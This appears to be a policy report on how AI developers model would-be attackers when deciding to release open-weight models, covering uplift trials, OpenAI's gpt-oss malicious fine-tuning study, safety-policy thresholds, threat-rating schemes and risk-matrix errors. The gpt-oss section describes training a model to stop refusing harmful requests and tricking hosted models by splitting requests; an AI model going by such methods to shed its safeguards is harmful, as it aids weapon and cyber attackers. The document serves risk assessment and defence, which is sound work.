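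A trial's average can hide the exceptional people who matter most. If one novice in 1,000 has unusual talent and persistence, a trial with 77 people using models will probably not include such a person, and one who did take part would barely change the average. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study, argues that researchers should stop aiming for statistical tests and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions might reveal how an exceptional participant succeeded, but they cannot show how common such people are.

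Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished how well people use a model today from how well they will use it in a few years. A developer who publishes the weights has to judge that future use before release. The published trials are also quickly becoming outdated, since anyone can now download a model with greater general ability than those Hong and colleagues tested in mid-2025.

### The case for and against focusing on the lone attacker

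Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a British biosecurity specialist, argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave terrorist groups and states "dangerously under-examined". They add that a test about pandemic viruses reveals little about chemical weapons or explosives, which involve different technical steps. Companies also lack the classified intelligence needed to judge what groups and states are doing, so Hersman and Nelson want governments and companies to pool what they know.

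Righetti gives two reasons for studying the lone attacker anyway. An epidemic could kill more than 100,000 people, more than most other attacks could, whoever starts it. Lone actors are also among the least able attackers today, so AI could make a bigger difference to them. By Righetti's count, more than 100 times as many people have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering as have a doctorate in laboratory biology, which strengthens the argument. Righetti doesn't claim the other categories are unimportant, and treats the resulting estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

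The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people with a lot of room to improve may still not improve. About 95% of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study failed the core tasks with or without a model. A sub-expert has less room to improve but may be much closer to success. The trials so far cannot settle which group gains more, because nearly all of them recruited novices.

Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, doubts that a lone actor, terrorist group or state would use AI to develop a biological weapon. A disturbed loner can buy a rifle, no existing terrorist group obviously has such ambitions, and a state with a biological weapons programme can manage with what it already has. Mauroni accepts that an unrestricted model could help with some intermediate steps, but considers the remaining obstacles large. The point about states assumes that they want only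 the kind of weapon they could already make. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience disagrees, warning in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI could help even a state such as Russia build something worse than nature has produced. For a state, uplift would mean that its experts could do more than they can now, which a trial with novices could not detect.

Terrorist groups have received the least attention in experiments. Gupta and colleagues mention an early RAND study that gave 15 teams a planning exercise and found no significant benefit from the models of summer 2023, but those models are long out of date and the teams only wrote plans. Researchers could represent a group better with small teams of trained biologists working outside their own specialities, which would also test the sub-expert. State programmes are harder to imitate because the relevant experts are few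 and much of what they know is secret. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) suggests that future work examine how misuse differs between states and other attackers. A developer about to publish weights would have to rely largely on governments for such work, because companies lack their access to intelligence and security-cleared scientists.

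## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the attackers named in safety policies

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after testing how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker assumed in the tests and explains how the results contributed to the decision to release the models.

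Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss using malicious fine-tuning, in which they trained the model further to make it as capable as possible at harmful tasks. Developers of other open models had reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this missed the main problem, because it tests the model as released and an attacker can change it.

### The assumed attacker

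The attacker in the study has technical expertise, understands machine learning and can collect specialist data on harmful tasks. This attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. The attacker lacks the skill and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, and one who could do so would have little need for gpt-oss.

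A seven-figure budget is at least $1 million, the entire budget of an OC3 operation on RAND's scale. The description gives no team size, deadline or motive, so the attacker's exact tier is unclear. To imitate this attacker, OpenAI used its most effective internal training methods, which were probably better than most real attackers could manage.

### Thresholds for novices and experts

The study measured gpt-oss against OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety policy. Such a policy sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's has two thresholds, High and Critical, and in biology and chemistry each refers to a kind of attacker:

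- A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
- A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

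AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. With 1,000 determined novices, the first reading means an average of 0.1 successful attackers and the second means 1,000.

The High threshold is about novices, but the study's attacker is an expert with a large budget. This makes sense because a novice can use a copy that an expert has modified. Wallace and colleagues also note that a novice probably couldn't have built some of their training data, so the results help estimate an upper bound on what novices could gain. If a model stays below High after experts have modified it, a novice's own modifications are unlikely to make it more capable than the experts did.

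A high score would not have shown that novices could cause harm with the model, because no novices took part, and most novices in the laboratory trial failed with or without AI help. A low score is reassuring only if no later attacker does better than OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI's own policy treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since tools and methods keep improving, which is hard to reconcile with the "worst case" in the study's title.

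The cyber thresholds are based on what the model can do, so a model reaches High, for example, if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. An expert attacker suits this test because Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to work on a larger scale.

### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on specialist biology data and trained it to use a web browser better.

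They compared the result with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse requests. The o3 version represented what an attacker might get through hosted access by tricking the model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against open models | Modified gpt-oss against o3 |
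|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory methods | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Lower |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory methods | Clearly higher | Lower |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing | About equal on average |

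The modified model beat the approximate expert score of 20% on the long written answers. It scored below the 80th percentile of experts, which was 54%, on finding errors in published methods.

The table probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over the other open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for harm, as an attacker could. When they tested gpt-oss as released and without browsing, another open model matched or nearly matched it on most of their tests.

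OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. The halving had no obvious effect, since the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped that reducing the data would be an easy safeguard. Wallace and colleagues suggest the result may also mean that attackers can't gain much quickly by putting biology data back. They did not test this, and they list the omission as a way their study might have underestimated the risk.

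### The cyber results

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find hidden text. Its score on separate, professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. They also tested models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

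Removing refusals did not improve gpt-oss's performance on the cyber tasks because the model had never refused them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as mishandling tools, managing time badly and stopping too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so a little more training on cyber tasks did not correct these weaknesses.

An attacker can also try again after failing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of some software might be willing to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably alert the defenders.

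The study may have underestimated what the model can do. The training data included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and the model used only basic tools. Other researchers have improved results with more elaborate tools.

### OpenAI's reasons for release

OpenAI argued that the modified model was on average no more capable than o3, which it had judged to be below High in both fields. It also argued that, compared with existing open models, the modified model might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the weights, along with threat models and safeguards.

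The margin below the High threshold in biology may have been narrow. In July 2025, a few weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the approach sensible on its face but object that it compares the model with a baseline that keeps changing, relies on OpenAI's internal framework and had no external oversight. The last objection needs some qualification, because SecureBio helped run tests, and both SecureBio and the evaluation group METR commented on the work. But neither had authority over the release, so OpenAI both described the attacker and made the decision.

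### Attackers in twelve safety policies

OpenAI's study was unusually specific about its attacker. For *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang collected the safety policies that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of someone who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Seven policies describe such a person for both cyberattacks and weapons. Anthropic's does so only for weapons, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI do so for neither.

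Magic's policy is among the most precise. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack on critical infrastructure. Amazon's policy describes a cyber attacker who also has an undergraduate's understanding, but its weapons attacker is only "a non-subject matter expert". G42 refers to a person with introductory biology experience and, elsewhere, more vaguely to "a determined actor".

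Seven is a generous count for cyberattacks because it includes Google and Meta. Google's policy lists well-resourced states as possible thieves of the weights, but doesn't specify who would gain from using the model. Meta's entry describes only how hard the flaws are to find, which would take expert teams at least a month.

It is hard to judge whether a test is realistic without a description of the attacker. James Zhang asks whether an evaluation should give a model five attempts at a task or 100, which depends on the attacker's time and money. How much weight to give the estimate of 367 attempts for gpt-oss depends on the same things. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers spell out the skills, tools and resources an attack requires and the capability of different attackers,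 from novices to advanced groups.

### Five policies compared

Several companies have since changed the policies covered in the survey. The table uses the newest wording for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the February 2025 wording for Microsoft.

| Developer | Less capable attacker (weapons) | More capable attacker (weapons) | Attacker who would gain (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Expert developing a new threat | Small organisations |
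| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Well-resourced team | No cyber threshold |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | None | None |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Well-resourced, highly skilled groups | None |
| Microsoft (2025) | Medium-skilled person, such as one with a science or engineering education | Expert with a doctorate in a related field | Several, from low-skilled actors to well-resourced experts |

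The reference to small organisations in OpenAI's row comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document on how the company meets Californian and European law. It covers incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its biological and chemical thresholds still refer to the same novice and expert as the Preparedness Framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has replaced the version in the table and describes its weapons category as significant uplift to "an actor seeking to develop and deploy" such a weapon.

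Google classifies attackers by resources, Meta by skill and resources, and OpenAI by training, as does Anthropic's first threshold. A biologist with a doctorate who works alone and has $5,000 would fall under Google's threshold as a low-resourced actor. For OpenAI, the biologist is more than a novice, but the expert threshold concerns new threats, so help with a known pathogen would not count towards it. OpenAI also puts models that give experts "minor uplift" in its lowest risk category. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers highly skilled people working with known agents, but its scenarios assume a well-resourced group. A model that mainly helped lone biologists could therefore reach Google's threshold without clearly reaching OpenAI's or Meta's.

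Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most explicit about what the stronger attacker lacks. Its example is a team that has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes, but would still need to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace that specialist in developing a weapon with the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. This definition describes uplift directly because it specifies both what the attacker has and what the model would add.

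Anthropic has changed its description of this attacker more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for helping "moderately resourced state programs". The April 2026 version of its policy, which James Zhang quotes, referred to moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the version in force since July refers to a well-resourced team. Test results for one of these attackers don't automatically apply to another. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state program, which leaves open how much the model would help a smaller team.

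### Open-weight developers without a published attacker

In April 2026, James Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they worried about. The most detailed policies came mainly from companies that keep their weights closed and so have more control over their models after release. DeepSeek or MiniMax may have published a policy since then.

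Özcan and colleagues noticed a similar gap when gpt-oss was released. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. A developer may consider attackers privately, but outsiders can't check assumptions it hasn't published. Moonshot, for example, reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, so it evidently had some kind of misuse in mind.

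### How small steps add up

OpenAI's marginal argument depends on what other developers have already released. Suppose that a dangerous level of ability corresponds to 60 points on some test, that the best open model scores 40, and that each new release beats the last by 4 points, which is roughly gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal increase, but the fifth release would reach the dangerous level.

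Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their comparison with o3 does this, because OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that new releases do not move. Google similarly measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and Meta against one without general-purpose AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline.

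The policies are less strict about what developers must do once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An open-weight release would struggle to meet the last condition if the rival model were also open, since attackers can remove the safeguards from both. Google considers the marginal risk likely to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic used to promise to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did, but dropped that promise because one company's restraint cannot keep the total risk low. Small steps can therefore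 weaken the case for acting when a model crosses a threshold, even though they don't hide the crossing.

The best defence of the gpt-oss release is that withholding it would have achieved little. If DeepSeek and Alibaba matched it within weeks, as Özcan and colleagues report, OpenAI could have delayed attackers by only those weeks. But every developer in a series of releases can make the same argument, so it gives no basis for deciding which release to withhold. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that impose stricter conditions as models become more capable. These would directly address the cumulative effect of successive releases if they applied to all the leading open-weight developers.

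### Open models since gpt-oss

Developers of the best open models can no longer make the absolute argument, at least in the form OpenAI used. OpenAI could show that gpt-oss was no more capable on average than o3, a closed model from early 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails the best closed models by only about three months, is almost certainly well ahead of o3.

The change is clearest in cyber security. The modified gpt-oss could not complete even an easy simulated network without hints. About a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network once in the British and American government tests, and GLM-5.3 was building working browser attacks. The tests differ, so they don't give an exact rate of progress.

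Closed models have since crossed the thresholds that gpt-oss stayed below. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI had already rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. If open models remain six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, an open model as capable as Astra would probably appear in the first half of 2027.

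Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that, before safeguards, Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities likely crossed Meta's own threshold for "high risk". Meta added safeguards and released the model as the basis of its Meta AI assistant. Meta applies the same standards to open and closed releases, so publishing Muse Spark's weights would require safeguards that still worked after an attacker had modified the model.

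Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular harmful tasks. They also called for more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

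## Capability alone or capability with intent

OpenAI described the attacker in its gpt-oss tests by skill, computing power and money, without mentioning what the attacker wants. RAND's single scale also defines its tiers by what attackers have and can do. Other schemes also grade either how determined the attacker is or what the attacker hopes to achieve. The choice of scheme affects a release decision because publishing a model can give new abilities to many people, most of whom would never use them to cause harm.

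### Sandia's generic threat matrix

Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) wrote *Categorizing Threat* at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US Department of Energy. The paper sorts attackers into eight levels, of which level 1 is the most dangerous. The researchers wanted intelligence agencies to be able to warn power companies about a group by giving its level, without naming it or revealing secrets about it.

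An analyst first rates the attacker on six attributes. Three describe commitment:

- Intensity is how determined the attacker is and what it will risk. An attacker with low intensity will not accept prison or death, while one with high intensity accepts any consequence.
- Stealth is how well the attacker keeps its plans and organisation secret.
- Time is how long it can spend preparing an attack.

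The other three describe resources:

- Technical personnel is the number of people who can build and use the attacker's weapons.
- Knowledge has two ratings, one for computers and one for physical ("kinetic") systems.
- Access is the ability to place a member inside a restricted building or network.

| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access |
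|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Several groups of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Several groups of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
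| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | A few | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | A few | Low | Low | Low |

The analyst then picks the level whose profile is most like the attacker's. The ratings allow 3,888 combinations, so most possible attackers match none of the eight profiles exactly. An attacker can also be equally close to two profiles, even though neighbouring profiles differ in at least three ratings. Suppose a group has tens of technical staff, months to years to prepare, low access and medium ratings for everything else. It differs from level 6 in two ratings and from level 7 in two others.

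Unlike RAND's tiers, Sandia's levels are not nested. Level 5 attackers have less stealth and cyber knowledge than level 4 attackers but greater intensity, so a defence that relies on fear of arrest might stop level 4 attackers but fail against level 5 attackers.

Only intensity is purely a matter of will, since keeping a secret is a skill and having years to prepare is partly a matter of resources. Duggan and colleagues left out motives and goals because they considered them subjective. The matrix therefore grades how hard an attacker would try, but not what the attacker would try to do. A companion report, *A Threat Analysis Framework as Applied to Critical Infrastructures* (Duggan and Michalski, 2007), treats discovering intent as a separate part of the analysis.

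Even intensity is hard to rate when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, because there is no attack yet to infer it from. Duggan and colleagues tested the matrix on the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. They placed the attacker somewhere in levels 1 to 3 and inferred high intensity from how long the attacks lasted and what had provoked them, the removal of a Soviet war memorial. They also had to assume that a single organisation was responsible, which nobody had established.

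The matrix describes lone attackers poorly. Duggan and colleagues assume that one person or a few people will lack high knowledge, because they cannot run a research programme, and high intensity, because they are unlikely to sacrifice themselves. But the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was an expert, and some lone attackers expect to die.

Uplift from a model would also be hard to record. The knowledge rating excludes expertise that a group finds or buys outside its own ranks. Technology and funding count as "multipliers", which can strengthen an attacker but do not change its level. On a literal reading, a group that downloaded a very capable model would stay at the same level.

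### NIST's three separate ratings

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* is for organisations assessing threats to their own computer systems. It rates an attacker's capability, intent and targeting separately, each on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

NIST's template has separate columns for an attacker's capability, intent and targeting, so a skilled vandal and an unskilled saboteur are rated differently. Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunities. The lowest intent rating describes someone who wants to disrupt or deface systems and does not care about detection, and the highest describes someone who wants to cripple or destroy a core function of the organisation. Targeting ranges from attackers who may have no particular victim in mind to those who persistently study one organisation and its key staff.

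The intent scale grades the effect an attacker seeks, regardless of motive. A gang that shuts down a hospital's computers for ransom would rate high or very high, even though it only wants money. The ratings depend on whose risk the analyst is assessing. The same gang might study a bank for months and ignore a power station, so a developer publishing weights worldwide could not give it a single targeting score.

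### Six attributes and two attackers

James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the source of the survey of safety policies, also proposes a scheme for describing attackers before an open-weight release. Zhang grades an attacker on six attributes, with 29 tiers in total, and does not combine the grades into an overall level. The table shows each attribute's range and two example attackers from the paper.

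| Attribute | Lowest to highest tier | Radicalized graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Uses existing interfaces; redefines what is possible | 2 of 5, runs own models | 3 of 5, builds systems around models |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; intuitive mastery | 3 of 5, can plan an approach | 2 of 5, knows the concepts |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster; a large institution | 1 of 5, works alone | 2 of 5, five people with an informal leader |
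| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; large permanent facilities | 2 of 4, shared university laboratory | 3 of 4, purpose-built systems |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | 1 of 5, under $1,000 | 3 of 5, $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day; over six months | 4 of 5, one to six months | 2 of 5, one day to a week |

The evidence behind the tiers varies in quality. For the money tiers, James Zhang drew on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, but found little data on the most expensive operations. The time tiers combine how long American terrorists spent planning with how long hackers went unnoticed inside a network. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack and treats both as rough guides.

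Adding up the tier numbers gives the researcher 13 and the criminal group 15, out of a possible 29. The two are in different tiers on all six attributes, even though someone could call both "moderately capable" based on their totals.

The label doesn't show what each attacker lacks. The researcher already knows the biology and has months to work, but has no partners and little money. A model would help this person most with planning and solving practical problems, so James Zhang suggests testing it on long planning tasks with participants who have real expertise. The criminals have money and some skill with AI but know little about their target, so Zhang suggests testing over several sessions whether a model supplies that knowledge. A developer that used the same biology quiz for both might find little uplift for the researcher and learn nothing about the criminals.

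The label also doesn't show how each would get access to a large open model. The researcher could not afford to run Kimi K3 on rented chips for even a day, and would probably depend on a hosted copy. The criminals could afford to run a private copy for their whole week.

Attackers can be put in the wrong tier even when the tiers are detailed. James Zhang says the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication better than the second. The criminal group rents its infrastructure but is placed in a tier for attackers who own theirs. Both differences affect whether an attacker can run a model privately, so they matter for open weights.

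The scheme has no attribute for motive. The written descriptions mention motives, ideology for the researcher and financial gain for the criminals, but the grades do not reflect them. A researcher who wanted to poison one colleague could have the same six grades as one who wanted to start an epidemic. Motive is missing because James Zhang chose attributes that describe an attacker's capacity to cause harm with AI. Zhang also allows for new attributes, and motive would be an obvious one to add.

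### Why a planner might ignore intent

Attackers hide their intentions, so analysts have to infer them from statements, past behaviour or reputation. Duggan and colleagues worried that a well-known group's name brings in assumptions from the news media and personal opinion, and that analysts chase the "threat of the day" while overlooking groups that get less attention. Staff, equipment and training are often easier to check, though not always easy. In a later Sandia report, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues observed that threats in general are easier to list than to describe, and easier to describe than to measure.

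Intent can also change quickly, for example when a war starts, a government falls or an employee develops a grudge. Attackers may also change some part of their intent in response to a defence, such as by turning to another target. NIST calls this "threat shifting".

Because intent can change, the case for judging attackers by capability alone is stronger for open weights than for hosted access. Suppose a capable group has no hostile aims now but has a 5% chance of acquiring them each year. It then has a 23% chance of turning hostile within five years and a 40% chance within ten. A developer that hosts its model can cut the group off then, but one that has published the weights cannot. The later years matter less if better models have replaced this one by then.

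### Why intent still matters

A planner who looks only at ability will count many harmless people as threats. Suppose a release gives 10,000 biologists the ability to carry out some attack. If one in 10,000 would ever try it, the release adds one attacker, but if one in 100 would, it adds 100. The change in ability is the same in both cases.

A state that is able to attack may still decide not to because it fears retaliation. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that deterrence is important in security, although it plays no part in analysing accidents. Such reluctance probably helps explain RAND's low score for a military takeover.

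Criminals usually want money, and killing thousands of people is unlikely to bring them any. A model that helped with biological weapons might therefore add little to the danger from an extortion gang, while one that helped with breaking into computer systems might add a lot. A gang that wants only money may still cause deaths it did not intend, for example by disabling a hospital.

Some attackers who are able but afraid of being caught might also become willing to attack if a model's weights are released. Deterrence depends on the victim finding out who attacked, which doesn't always happen. Estonia, for example, never managed to attribute the 2007 attacks to another state. An attacker who runs a downloaded model privately leaves no record of requests with the developer, which removes one way of being caught.

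Attackers' broad motives change less than their particular plans. Extortion gangs will probably still want money in ten years, but it is much harder to predict whether a certain government will attack next year. A planner can reasonably use broad motives to decide which harms to expect from which attackers. The fact that a capable group seems peaceful today is a much weaker reason to publish a dangerous model.

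Judgements of capability and intent are easier to revise when they are kept separate. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) puts the likelihood of an attack in its own phase, after the phases on consequences and security weaknesses. An analyst who learned something new about an attacker's aims could update that phase without repeating the earlier ones.

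### How multiplying scores goes wrong

Someone who rates capability and intent separately may multiply the scores to get a single ranking. This can put attackers in the wrong order, because ordinal scores give only the order of the levels, not the distances between them.

NIST's scales, for example, divide values from 0 to 100 into ratings with scores of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. Values from 21 to 79 score 5, and values from 80 to 95 score 8. NIST does not define these values as probabilities, but if they were, intent could be the chance that an attacker tries and capability the chance that an attempt succeeds.

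| Invented attacker | Chance of trying | Chance of success if it tries | Chance of a successful attack | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 79% | 62% | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| B | 21% | 80% | 17% | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| C | 21% | 21% | 4% | 5 × 5 = 25 |

B has the highest score, although A is more than three times as likely as B to carry out a successful attack. A and C have equal scores even though A's chance is 14 times C's. A score of 0 also makes the whole product 0, so a very capable attacker with very low intent would drop out of the ranking, but NIST's definition of very low intent still describes someone who wants to disrupt or deface systems.

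*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed the same kind of error in risk matrices, which are tables that combine ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, using a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

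For mass-casualty attacks, capability and intent may well be inversely related, if the most capable attackers are states that fear retaliation and the most willing are individuals with few means. Multiplying capability and intent scores can then rank attackers in the wrong order. Suppose each attacker's chance of trying and its chance of success if it tries add up to 75%, and each chance scores 1 if it is below 50% and 2 otherwise. An attacker with a 35% chance of trying and a 40% chance of success scores 1 × 1 = 1, and has a 14% chance of carrying out a successful attack. An attacker with chances of 70% and 5% scores 2 × 1 = 2, but has only a 3.5% chance of doing so. The order is wrong for every such pair, because two scores of 1 always mean a chance above 12.5%, and a score of 2 on either measure always means 12.5% or less.

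### What probabilities would require

Replacing scores with probabilities removes these errors but requires much more information. For each kind of attacker, a planner would have to estimate the chance of an attempt over a stated period and the chance that an attempt succeeds, both with and without the release. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes plans for a tool of this kind, which would put numerical estimates into attack trees, diagrams of the steps an attack needs.

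Even with good estimates of each factor, multiplying them may misstate expected harm, because the factors can be correlated. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises the formula that American agencies used to set priorities for protection against terrorism, partly because it ignores such correlations. Splitting attackers into tiers captures some of the correlation, but attackers within a tier also choose whether and when to act.

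Brown and Cox give the example of an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some minimum. A patient attacker sets a high minimum, so it attacks less often but succeeds in a larger share of attempts. The chance of success therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, and an analyst who treats it as a fixed property of the target will misjudge it.

The attacker's information matters too. In another of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. With no other information, the attacker chooses B, so the defender should put everything into stopping B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker learns B will fail and tries A instead. With the casualty figures in the example, defending only against B would then save an expected 540,000 lives, and dividing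 the defence between both plans would save 576,000.

If the attacker can research both plans, the chance of any attack falls from 100% to 72%, because the attacker drops plans that would fail. By Brown and Cox's numbers, every attack that goes ahead then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack before any defence is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can research neither plan. Brown and Cox nevertheless call this case the lowest risk to the defender. An AI model that helped attackers check their plans could similarly lead to fewer attempts but more harm.

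Defenders often cannot know what an attacker will learn, so Brown and Cox suggest working with a range of plausible probabilities and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. A developer could use low and high estimates of each attacker's intent to compare publishing the weights with offering hosted access. The result would depend heavily on the high estimates, and estimates based only on intentions that groups have already announced would miss changes in intent after the release.

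## Attackers whose results did not match their resources

Scales that rank attackers by money, staff and skill are based on the assumption that attackers with more of these can do more harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s, had thousands of members, tens of millions of dollars and a group of trained scientists. As far as anyone knows, its biological attacks harmed nobody. Its two large attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed 20 people. The September 11 hijackers killed almost 3,000 people with a far smaller budget and no weapons programme.

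The table compares them with two other attackers who achieved a lot with modest means. Aum has two rows because its biological and chemical programmes had very different results.

| Attacker | People | Money | Duration | Expertise | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological programme | A few senior members and their helpers | No separate figure | About five years, with breaks | A former graduate student in virology, a junior doctor | No known casualties |
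| Aum, sarin programme | About 100 to build and run the factory | About $69 million | About two years | A chemist with a master's degree, the same doctor | 20 killed, thousands sought treatment |
| September 11 hijackers | 19, plus organisers abroad | About $900,000 | More than two years | Four trained pilots | 2,977 killed |
| 2001 anthrax letters | One, according to the FBI | No good estimate | Days to months of preparation | A career anthrax researcher, according to the FBI | 5 killed, 17 others ill |
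| Lapsus$ hackers | A loose group that included several teenagers | No good estimate, but mostly cheap methods | About a year | Good at deceiving company staff | Data thefts from large companies, no known deaths |

The two sums are in 2026 dollars and come from James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Zhang based the figure for Aum on Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith's *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (2016), which treats the cult's weapons work as an engineering project. The sarin death counts, 13 in Tokyo in 1995 and seven in Matsumoto in 1994, come from the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020*.

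On these figures, Aum spent about 77 times as much as the hijackers, but the hijackers killed about 150 times as many people. James Zhang's money scale puts Aum in its top tier and the hijackers two tiers lower.

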